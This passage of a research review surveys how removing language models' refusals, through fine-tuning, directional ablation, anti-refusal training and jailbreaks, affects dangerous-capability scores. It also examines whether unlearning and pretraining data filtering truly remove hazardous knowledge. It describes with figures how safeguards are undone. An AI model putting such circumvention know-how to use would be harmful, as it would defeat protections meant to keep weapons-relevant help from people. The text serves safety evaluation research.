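The accuracy is measured on WMDP's benign multiple-choice questions, and the compliance rate on 1,111 open-ended harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A language model wrote the harmful questions, and a safety classifier removed any it labeled harmless. The StrongREJECT evaluator judges whether the tested model complied, but the model's answers to the harmful questions are not checked for correctness.

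Suppose a released model answers 80% of the WMDP questions correctly and complies with 5% of the harmful requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95% and doesn't change accuracy, the capability becomes 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The safety gap is 0.76 − 0.04 = 0.72, all of it due to the increase in compliance.

### Reading knowledge from answer probabilities

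The method depends on measuring accuracy without interference from refusals. Models rarely refuse WMDP questions, but some refusals could still lower the score, so Dombrowski and colleagues use likelihood-based scoring. They read the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply, and count the most probable as its answer.

In this invented example, the correct option is B.

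| First token of the reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "I", which opens a refusal | 0.90 |
| A | 0.01 |
| B | 0.06 |
| C | 0.02 |
| D | 0.01 |

If the model replied in the usual way, it would almost certainly refuse and get no credit. Likelihood-based scoring leaves out the 0.90 and compares only the probabilities of the four letters. B is the most probable, so the model gets the question right.

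The method assumes that refusal training lowers the probabilities of all four answer letters by about the same factor. If it lowered the correct letter's probability more than the others', the ranking would change and the method would underestimate the model's knowledge. In that case, removing the refusals should raise accuracy. Accuracy on WMDP hardly changes, which suggests that the assumption holds there.

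Likelihood-based scoring takes the answer from the first token, so the model cannot reason before answering. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that letting Anthropic's Claude models reason first raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point on WMDP's biology questions, but by 25 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Likelihood-based scoring is therefore a reasonable test of recall, but it would greatly understate a model's ability to solve problems.

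### Results for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from one billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed refusals by fine-tuning and by directional ablation, but could not produce a good ablated version of the largest Llama model. The table gives the Llama results for biology, where "fine-tuned" means trained on harmful requests with compliant answers.

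| Llama 3 model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Compliance, original | Compliance, fine-tuned | Compliance, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 3B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 70B (version 3.3) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 405B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | – |

Accuracy rose with model size, from roughly 55% to 85%, but removing the refusals by ablation changed it by no more than one percentage point in any of these models. Results in the other subjects were similar. Fine-tuning changed the 405B model's accuracy from 73% to 74% in chemistry and left it at 62% in cybersecurity.

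Likelihood-based scoring found almost as much knowledge in the models that refused as in the models that didn't. Removing refusals changed whether the models would use that knowledge to answer a harmful request, so on this evidence it is slightly misleading to say that the knowledge returns.

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful biology requests. The exceptions were the 70B models, which complied with 18% in version 3.3 and 39% in version 3.1. The paper's summary lists compliance of up to 95% after refusals were removed, but its detailed results show 99% or 100% for the ablated 70B models.

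With fine-tuning, the safety gap in biology comes to about 0.32 for the 1B model, 0.45 for 3B, 0.53 for 8B, 0.49 for 70B and 0.65 for 405B. It generally widens with size, partly because larger models know more and partly because they complied more often after the same kind of training. The gap dips at 70B because the original 70B model already answered many of the requests.

That dip shows that a model can have a small gap and still be unsafe. The gap measures how much the safeguards were holding back, so a model with weak safeguards has a small gap however much it knows. The smallest Qwen model complied with 74% of the harmful biology requests before anyone altered it. Fine-tuning on harmful data made it less accurate and less compliant, so its gap is about −0.15.

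The gap also widened with size in the Qwen family, but largely because the larger original models refused more often. The original 1.5B model complied with 75% of the biology requests and the 72B model with 21%. Once ablated, they complied with 92% and 98%. The gap therefore grew from about 0.10 to 0.65, while the effective dangerous capability after removal grew only from 0.60 to 0.82. The capability after removal is more useful for judging how dangerous an altered model could be, and the gap for judging how much depends on the safeguards.

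### Guessing and benign questions

Guessing alone scores about 25% on WMDP, so a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would have an effective dangerous capability of 0.25. The original 0.5B Qwen model had almost the same score in cybersecurity (0.34 accuracy × 0.73 compliance ≈ 0.25), and its accuracy was only a little better than chance.

A standard correction puts guessing at zero and a perfect score at one:

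corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

Correcting for guessing lowers the 1B Llama model's biology accuracy from 0.57 to 0.43 and the 405B model's from 0.85 to 0.80. The safety gap after fine-tuning is then about 0.24 for the smallest model and 0.62 for the largest, compared with 0.32 and 0.65 without the correction. Guessing inflates small models' scores the most, so the corrected gap grows more steeply with model size.

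A harder problem is that the measure multiplies accuracy on benign questions by the compliance rate on harmful ones, which assumes that the model would be equally accurate on both. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate will be too high if models are less able to answer dangerous questions. Suppose a model complies with 95% of harmful requests and gets 80% of the benign questions right, but would get only 30% of the dangerous ones right. The measure gives 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, but the true figure is 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285.

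The assumption could easily fail, since WMDP leaves out sensitive material and some developers filter such material out of their training data.

The compliance rate may depend on the quality of a model's answers as well as on whether it refuses. If StrongREJECT's quality ratings affect the rate, the measure counts ability twice. This could help explain why the 1B Llama model complied with only 67% of biology requests after ablation. Some of its responses to the other 33% may have been poor attempts at an answer rather than refusals.

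These models are also old. Dombrowski and colleagues tested only two families, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. A current open-weight model would probably get near the maximum score on WMDP. The test would then barely distinguish between models by knowledge, and the safety gap would depend almost entirely on compliance.

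### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss used harder tests and more thorough training. Before the model's release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make a copy of it as dangerous as possible to find out the most harm a capable attacker could do with it. They worked mainly with the larger version, which has about 117 billion parameters.

One of their tests, Gryphon Free Response, asks for long written answers about five stages of creating a biological threat. A language model marks the answers against detailed rubrics. The human expert baseline is about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on this test because it refused to answer.

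Wallace and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model not to refuse. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. After that, they trained it on biological data and on using a web browser to answer biological questions, and its score on Gryphon Free Response passed the expert baseline.

Much of the rise from zero to above the expert level comes from the end of refusals rather than a gain in ability. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), all the helpful-only versions of gpt-oss appeared able to bring together information on all five stages. The expert baseline is also low. An expert who scores 20% has missed most of what the rubrics require, so a model could beat that score and still leave out a great deal.

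### Restored answers and added ability

An attacker who trains a model may end its refusals and also teach it something new. Testing the model after each stage of training separates the two effects:

total gain = (score after anti-refusal training − released score) + (score after further training − score after anti-refusal training)

The first difference mostly reflects answers that the model could already give and had been refusing to give. The second reflects added ability. For example, if a released model scores 0, the version with only anti-refusal training scores 25 and the fully trained version scores 32, then 25 points come from restored answers and 7 from added ability. (These numbers are invented.)

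METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release and recommended that OpenAI specify which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of capability. OpenAI responded by including results for a version that had only the anti-refusal training.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the anti-refusal training and the browser. Information that a model finds online is not knowledge that refusal training had hidden. Browsing is not necessarily a new skill either, since the released gpt-oss could already use a browser. A fair measure of recovered knowledge would compare versions with the same tools.

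Gryphon Free Response was the only one of the four main biology tests on which the released model refused often. The other three therefore measure what it could do when refusals were not the obstacle:

- ProtocolQA, as OpenAI adapted it, has 108 short-answer questions about errors in published laboratory protocols. OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer them to set a baseline.
- TroubleshootingBench covers 52 protocols that experts wrote from their own laboratory work and that are not available online. Twelve experts set its baseline.
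- A multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge asks about things that people usually learn only by working in a field or trying a procedure themselves.

No version of gpt-oss reached the main expert baseline on any of the three tests. On ProtocolQA that baseline was 54%, and OpenAI reports that every model it tested also scored below the median expert's 42%. On TroubleshootingBench, all the models scored below the 36.4% of an expert at the 80th percentile. On the tacit-knowledge test, they scored below the 80% that experts reach as a group, when their most common answer to each question is counted. They beat the 63% of an individual expert at the 80th percentile, so whether they outperformed experts on this test depends on the baseline.

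The failure on ProtocolQA is especially informative because OpenAI tried hard to prevent it. METR had recommended training on data more like the test, and OpenAI added protocols with errors deliberately inserted by another model. The trained gpt-oss still scored below the experts. METR considered this test important because OpenAI's stronger o3 model had beaten the expert baselines on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA.

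Removing a model's refusals therefore does not give it every skill a dangerous project would need. A model can be trained on thousands of protocols and still fail to work out why one went wrong. But these results come from a 2025 model, and a more capable model might pass the same tests as soon as it stopped refusing, or without ever having refused.

The cybersecurity tests are a useful comparison because the original gpt-oss never refused on them, so there were no withheld answers to restore. The additional training achieved little. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. On five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried imitating successful solutions and choosing among several attempts in various ways, but none of these methods added more than four percentage points.

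Most of the model's failures in cybersecurity had little to do with knowledge of the subject. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Removing refusals would not fix these problems, but general progress in AI agents could, so the low scores are weak evidence of what later models can do.

All these scores may be too low, even for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues point out that their datasets were fairly small, that they used simple software around the model, and that a more elaborate set-up might have produced higher scores. They also tried taking the most common of many answers to the biology questions, but this did not help.

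### What removing refusals costs in quality

If removing refusals badly damaged a model, the recovered knowledge would have limited use. Multiple-choice accuracy is a poor test of this damage because the model only has to rank four letters. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore also had the altered models write answers to 100 harmless trivia questions and used a Claude model to rate their quality.

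Fine-tuning made the answers worse, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points according to the paper's summary, but the largest drop in its detailed results is 23 points. The table compares the Llama models that the team fine-tuned on harmful data with the ablated ones.

| Llama 3 model | Quality, original | Quality, fine-tuned | Quality, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 3B | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
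| 8B | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 70B (version 3.3) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 405B | 0.97 | 0.92 | – |

Fine-tuning lowered the 8B model's quality by 23 points but didn't change its accuracy on WMDP. Ablation changed quality by no more than two points. Larger models lost less quality from fine-tuning, and the 405B model lost only five points. If that trend continues, this loss of quality will give little protection in the largest models, which matter most.

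The fine-tuning itself, rather than the loss of refusals, probably lowers the quality of the answers. The ablated models refused even less than the fine-tuned ones but wrote almost as well as the originals, and fine-tuning on harmless data also made the answers worse. Perhaps a model trained on a small set of answers learns their style as well as their compliance.

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared fine-tuning and ablation on more tasks, using three ordinary chat models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and three related models that reason before answering. Fine-tuning reduced refusals more in three of the six models, and ablation reduced them more in the other three. But on a set of tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following, fine-tuning lowered performance by 13.4% on average, compared with 2.2% for ablation.

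The fine-tuned models had particular trouble following instructions. Llama 3.1 8B's score on an instruction-following test fell from 79.9 to 30.9 after fine-tuning, while the ablated version scored 80.3. Fine-tuned models also made more things up. The share of meeting summaries with factual errors rose by an average of 41.2 percentage points after fine-tuning and fell by 1.7 points after ablation. On TruthfulQA, errors rose by 8.9 points after fine-tuning and 3.6 after ablation.

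False statements matter a great deal because someone who relies on a model for a dangerous procedure may be unable to tell which steps are invented.

Halloran also measured how often the models gave useful help with requests for cyberattacks. The ablated version of each model helped more often than the fine-tuned one. In three cases, the fine-tuned model helped less often than the original, although it refused less on StrongREJECT. One reasoning model's rate fell from 80.5% to 60.1%. Halloran concludes that "reduced refusal rates are necessary but not sufficient for harmful capability".

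The results support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. The original Llama 3.1 8B refused 98.4% of the StrongREJECT requests but gave useful replies to 98.1% of the requests for cyberattacks, so a model does not always have to refuse fewer StrongREJECT requests to give harmful help.

Fine-tuning can do less damage than it did in Halloran's study, which also trained the models on an unrelated text task. That extra task may account for much of the harm. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss with reinforcement learning and preserved its general scores. When Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's refusals in 2023, no benchmark score fell by more than three points. How much quality a model loses seems to depend heavily on the training data and how carefully the training is done.

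### Ablation and reasoning

Ablation also worsens some models' performance, though newer results on general knowledge mostly agree with the small effects that Arditi and colleagues found. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports MMLU scores for six models with between 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. In five of them, ablation changed the score by less than one percentage point. The score of the largest, Qwen3-32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, while removing a random direction instead gave 74.8%.

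These models had to answer with a single letter, so the test measured whether they could still recall facts, not whether they could still reason at length. When Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in four reasoning models, the models generally did worse on competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond and a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. The team suggests that this direction partly overlaps with directions the models use for other purposes.

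Halloran similarly found that ablation lowered general performance by no more than 0.6% in the three chat models, but by 5.4% and 5.5% in two of the three reasoning models. Long chains of reasoning cannot fully explain these losses, because the losses also appeared on short science questions.

A poorly estimated direction might explain part of the loss. In the Qwen3 reasoning model that lost 5.4%, ablation reduced the refusal rate only from 81.2% to 70.6%, so the direction Halloran removed seems to have had less to do with refusal than with other things. Wollschläger and colleagues had shown that a more carefully chosen direction has fewer side effects on TruthfulQA. The same may be true for reasoning, but none of these studies tested it.

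### Capability lost under jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals without changing the model, for example by disguising the request or surrounding it with misleading context. Jailbreaks are another way to find out what a refusing model knows, but they can also make its answers worse. In 2024, Souly and colleagues rewrote ordinary MMLU questions in the style of various jailbreaks, and models answered fewer of them correctly, even though the questions were harmless.

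To measure the loss precisely, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless subjects. Nobody can easily mark instructions for a weapon, but anyone can mark a mathematics problem. The team told or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then used eight methods to get answers anyway. They compared the results with the accuracy of the original model, which had never refused:

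jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy on the questions it answered) / original accuracy

Suppose the original model gets 90% of the problems right. Under a jailbreak, it answers 60% of them and gets 45% of those answers right. The jailbreak tax is (0.90 − 0.45) / 0.90 = 50%. The calculation leaves out the problems the model still refuses, so the tax measures lost ability separately from refusals.

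One jailbreak reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while others had almost no effect on accuracy. Even jailbreaks that got answers equally often could differ widely in how accurate those answers were. Fine-tuning the models to answer again largely preserved their accuracy in both subjects. The models had therefore kept their knowledge after being trained to refuse, and the jailbreaks caused the bad answers.

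This evidence is unusually direct because the team knew what each model could do before it learned to refuse. But the refusals were new and artificial, and real safety training is more extensive. The fine-tuning also used questions with correct answers from the same subject, so it could have refreshed some of the knowledge as well as ending the refusals.

To test real safety training, Nikolić and colleagues reworded arithmetic problems to mention bombs or drugs instead of everyday objects. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused about 93% of them. Jailbreaks got it to answer, but its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on the same problems reworded to mention unicorns and other strange but harmless things, so strange wording alone doesn't explain the loss.

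In 2025, larger models seemed to lose about as much accuracy as smaller ones when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues found similar losses in Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found a different pattern in newer models when they tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using five sets of science questions, most of them about biology. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning at the maximum setting, lost only 7.7%. Opus 4.6 lost 2% under the most effective attack.

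Stronger models lose less mainly because they can still understand a heavily disguised question. Weaker models often misread it and so don't use what they know. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question, as a determined attacker would, and reported the best result. The losses would be larger for a careless attacker. They recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to deploy.

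Jailbreaks reduced performance less on recall than on reasoning. The average loss across all the models was 12.0% on WMDP's biology questions and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because they had only five tests, and Nikolić and colleagues had found no clear increase in the loss on harder mathematics. In a preliminary experiment with a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. That version does not refuse, so the loss must have come from the jailbreak itself.

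Fine-tuning and ablation don't add this burden, because they change the model once and leave every question in plain language. A jailbreak score may therefore understate what the same model could do without refusals, especially if the model is weak or the task is long. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI trained gpt-oss not to refuse but used jailbreaks to get answers from three competing open-weight models on Gryphon Free Response, so the competing models' scores may be too low.

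## Whether knowledge removed from a model also comes back

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, so some developers have tried to remove the knowledge itself. Machine unlearning tries to erase it from a finished model, while filtering keeps it out of the pretraining data. Either can bring a model's WMDP score close to the 25% expected from guessing. But a low score doesn't prove the knowledge is absent, because the weights may still hold it in a form that the test doesn't elicit.

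### A test for hidden knowledge

A little training on other material may bring back knowledge that is hidden in a model, but a model that lacks the knowledge has to learn it from material that contains it. Fine-tuning on the dangerous subject doesn't show which is the case, because a model that answers correctly after training on 1,000 documents about toxins may have recovered old knowledge or learned it from the documents. Counting the training steps doesn't help much either, unless we know how many steps a model that never had the knowledge would need.

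Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, take a set of facts that a developer has tried to remove, train the model on some of them and test it on the rest. The facts have to be independent, so that none can be worked out from the others. If training on the first group restores answers about the second, those answers must still have been in the weights.

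They define removal using the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights of the trained model and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The fact is fully removed if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The equation means that if the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights would show no predictable difference. Since this is impractical to calculate for a large model, Deeb and Roger use an approximation based on the held-out facts:

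recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Suppose the original model gets 70% of the held-out questions right and the unlearned model gets 63%. The recovery rate is then 63/70 = 90%. Guessing would get about 25% of the questions right, which would give a recovery rate of 36%.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One method raises the model's loss on the unwanted facts, one disrupts its activations when the subject comes up, and one trains it on wrong answers. The facts came from WMDP, MMLU and a list of dated 20th-century events. In each case they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. After retraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. On the dated events, retraining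 brought most of the answers back even after much stronger unlearning had ruined the model's performance on other material.

To show that the retraining wasn't teaching the held-out facts, they also invented names and birthdays and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays, not far above guessing.

Unlearning seemed to work in only one case, which also involved the invented birthdays. When a model had learned them through fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. Guessing alone would give about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, so most of the knowledge had probably gone. Studies that teach a model made-up facts and then erase them may therefore overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining.

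A high recovery rate is strong evidence that knowledge was hidden, but a low one is weaker evidence that it is absent, because a model could hide each fact in a different part of its network. Exposing some facts would then not expose the others. The test also requires separate facts, so it is hard to apply to a skill such as programming, where practising one part improves the rest.

### Unlearning compared with refusal training

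Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared unlearning with refusal training in three versions of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. Two had undergone unlearning, one with a method called RMU and the other with one called NPO, and the third had been trained to refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions.

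| WMDP biology accuracy | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the safeguard in place | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on ten examples from outside the hazardous subjects | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Ten examples on other subjects cannot teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions about hazardous biology, so the weights must have kept most of those answers. RMU was the leading method for unlearning hazardous knowledge at the time, yet its effects were easier to reverse than those of refusal training. With 1,000 examples on other subjects, all three versions of the model recovered the knowledge fully.

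Unlearning hid the knowledge more thoroughly in one respect. When Łucki and colleagues read answers from the models' intermediate layers, the best layer gave 48.2% accuracy in the refusal-trained model and 31.8% in the RMU model. A developer who inspected only the activations might have concluded that RMU had erased the knowledge.

The refusal-trained model's low starting score is surprising because the team used likelihood-based scoring, and in tests by Dombrowski and colleagues that method recovered nearly all of a refusing model's knowledge. The results probably differ because this model's training data marked the correct answers themselves as replies to avoid, which made the correct letter less probable than the others.

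Later work on unlearning has reached similar conclusions. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined six methods and found that they tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to destroy much of the model's other knowledge.

### Tamper-resistant training

Ordinary unlearning doesn't prepare a model for someone who will later try to reverse it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR, which simulates such attempts during training. At each step, the developer works out how an attacker's fine-tuning would change the model, then adjusts the original weights so that this fine-tuning would achieve less. In simplified form, the objective is

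total loss = λ₁ × (safety loss after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (loss on ordinary material)

The first term is low if the safeguard survives the attack, the second is low if the model remains useful, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their relative weights.

The choice of safety loss made a large difference. When the model was trained to make the attacker's predictions as bad as possible, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding the model for staying uncertain about the dangerous material worked throughout the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

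That durability depended heavily on how the tests were run. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the original tests on the released TAR model and on a model with another defence, RepNoise. Random variation between runs could be enough to make either defence fail. In some of the RepNoise tests, the worst of five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Small changes to the training software or the wording of the test questions could also change the result.

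Qi and colleagues compare claims about a safeguard's durability with the certification of safes, where one rating means that a safe resists an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could make a similarly limited claim about a model. A general claim of durability would have to cover every way of changing the weights.

TAR was also the most resistant published model in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, but its general ability fell sharply. About eight points of the drop in its MMLU-Pro score came from failing to give answers in the required format, and the rest from wrong answers. When the team applied TAR themselves, it reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in two others. These tests measured compliance with harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about whether TAR removes knowledge.

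According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and developers can only increase the amount required. Hossain and colleagues note that papers on defences against fine-tuning often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but in independent tests, the best defences resisted several hundred.

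### Language models that never saw the material

If knowledge is filtered out of the training data, the model never learns it, so it doesn't have to be erased. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they removed documents related to biological threats from the training data.

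The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weaker filter was the same in the main stage. In the final stage, it used a small language model to review the flagged documents and keep those that seemed harmless, so it removed only 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models showed no clear loss of ability outside biology.

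The unfiltered model got about half of WMDP's biology questions right. The filtered models scored no better than chance when completing statements without a list of options. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining that disrupts a model's activations when a dangerous subject comes up. By this test, the filtered models lacked the knowledge, while circuit breaking had only hidden it.

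O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the defences added after pretraining did. Since a filtered model learns the subject for the first time, these results also give a rough idea of how much training a model needs when it starts without the knowledge. Unlearned models recover with far less training, which is further evidence that unlearning did not remove the knowledge.

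This resistance is still modest. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of what the models saw in pretraining, and the team points out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They expect getting good training data to be a bigger obstacle. Creating WMDP and the texts that go with it cost more than $200,000, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble.

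A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the team fine-tuned a model and also supplied the abstract. This is a serious limitation now that many models can search the web, although it matters less for information that is hard to find.

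The experiments covered one model size and one subject, and the models had no instruction tuning. The experiments also relied on multiple-choice questions, as most studies of WMDP do. The results may not apply to a model's general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies.

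### Protein models

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (October 2026) tested filtering on protein language models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, by predicting hidden parts of each sequence. They help biologists predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them as open-weight models, and some leave viral data out of the training data as a precaution.

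The team trained models of between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral sequences but performed almost the same as the unfiltered ones on other proteins. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, the score for predicting how mutations affect viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and 0.071 with it, on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking. On non-viral proteins, both versions' scores rose by about 0.23.

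The loss was uneven across viruses. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the damage to sequence prediction, and they were the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation prediction had worsened. In a model with 650 million parameters, filtering out 42 times as many entries made the loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as large.

Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size but stayed below $80 even for the largest model. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) therefore describes filtering as effective and selective, but not necessarily durable.

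The fine-tuning supplied the data that the filter had removed, so this result doesn't mean that the knowledge was hidden. In an experiment closer to the test with unrelated material, Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. Skill at predicting these effects partly carries over between proteins, so some improvement is likely even if the model knows little about viruses.

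The AI company Scale and its academic partners also studied open-weight biological models such as Evo 2, which works with genomes. They report that harmful knowledge may persist in the inner layers of such a model after developers filter its training data, and that common techniques can recover it. An attacker might therefore not need all the data that the developers removed.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, used a single design, and stopped training much earlier than usual. They measured general ability with viral proteins, and there is no accepted way to convert that ability into a level of risk.

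### OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini

OpenAI's results for gpt-oss were less encouraging than those from these two studies. Wallace and colleagues report that the company filtered harmful content out of the model's pretraining data and roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. OpenAI had not reduced the biology data this way for o4-mini, a proprietary model with similar scores on general tests. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini in biology.

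Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss so that refusals would not distort the comparison. The two models then performed similarly on biology tests. The researchers conclude that reducing the data brought no easy gains in safety. They add that an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text, since twice as much seems to have made little difference to o4-mini.

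This is weak evidence about filtering in general, because the comparison tested reducing the biology data rather than removing a subject. Suppose a fact appears 200 times in the training data. Halving the data leaves 100 appearances, which may be enough for the model to learn it, while a filter that catches 99% of them leaves two. Also, gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products that may differ in many ways besides their biology data. O'Brien et al. and Maiwald et al. trained models that differed only in whether their data was filtered, so they could attribute the difference in results to filtering with much more confidence.

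### Why the results differ

| Study | Change to the data | Effect on the model | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Removed documents flagged as related to biological threats | WMDP biology scores fell, to chance on one version of the test | Resisted up to 10,000 steps |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Removed viral proteins | Worse on viral proteins, little change elsewhere | Recovered for under $80 |
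| Wallace and colleagues | Halved some biology datasets | No clear effect | Scores rose on many biology tests, partly because refusals ended |

The first two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers judged durability by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with other defences, most of which fail much sooner. Maiwald and colleagues considered cost, and estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 if the attacker already had a suitable dataset.

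Access to that dataset may be the most important practical difference. Most of the protein sequences that a filter would remove are available in public databases, whereas an attacker would need expertise to assemble good text on biological weapons. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the data or to the models. Their results offer some support for controlling data, because models trained without particular viral families did worse mainly on those families and did not easily make up the loss by learning from other viruses.

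The breadth of the filter probably also matters. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering out a whole scientific domain protects more durably than filtering out a narrow topic within it. A narrow filter leaves closely related material in the data, and a model may be able to infer the missing content from it. They also warn that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered.

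How model size affects filtering remains uncertain. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so the few documents that a filter misses could teach them more. But in the protein study, filtering made a bigger difference as the models grew, because the models trained on unfiltered data gained so much from the extra data. The largest model in either controlled study had 6.9 billion parameters, compared with about 117 billion for gpt-oss.

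## Why hazard assessments test models without refusals

Filtering training data may keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model, but developers still rely mainly on refusals and on separate filters around the model to stop people from using the knowledge it contains. Both safeguards can fail. To decide how much protection a model needs, a developer has to know what the model could do without these safeguards, and can't learn that by testing the finished product.

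### Capability and the chance of failure

A capability test measures what a model could do if its safeguards failed, while a safeguard test measures how likely they are to fail. If the model still refuses requests during a capability test, its score reflects both what it can do and how well its safeguards hold, and a new jailbreak can make that score badly out of date.

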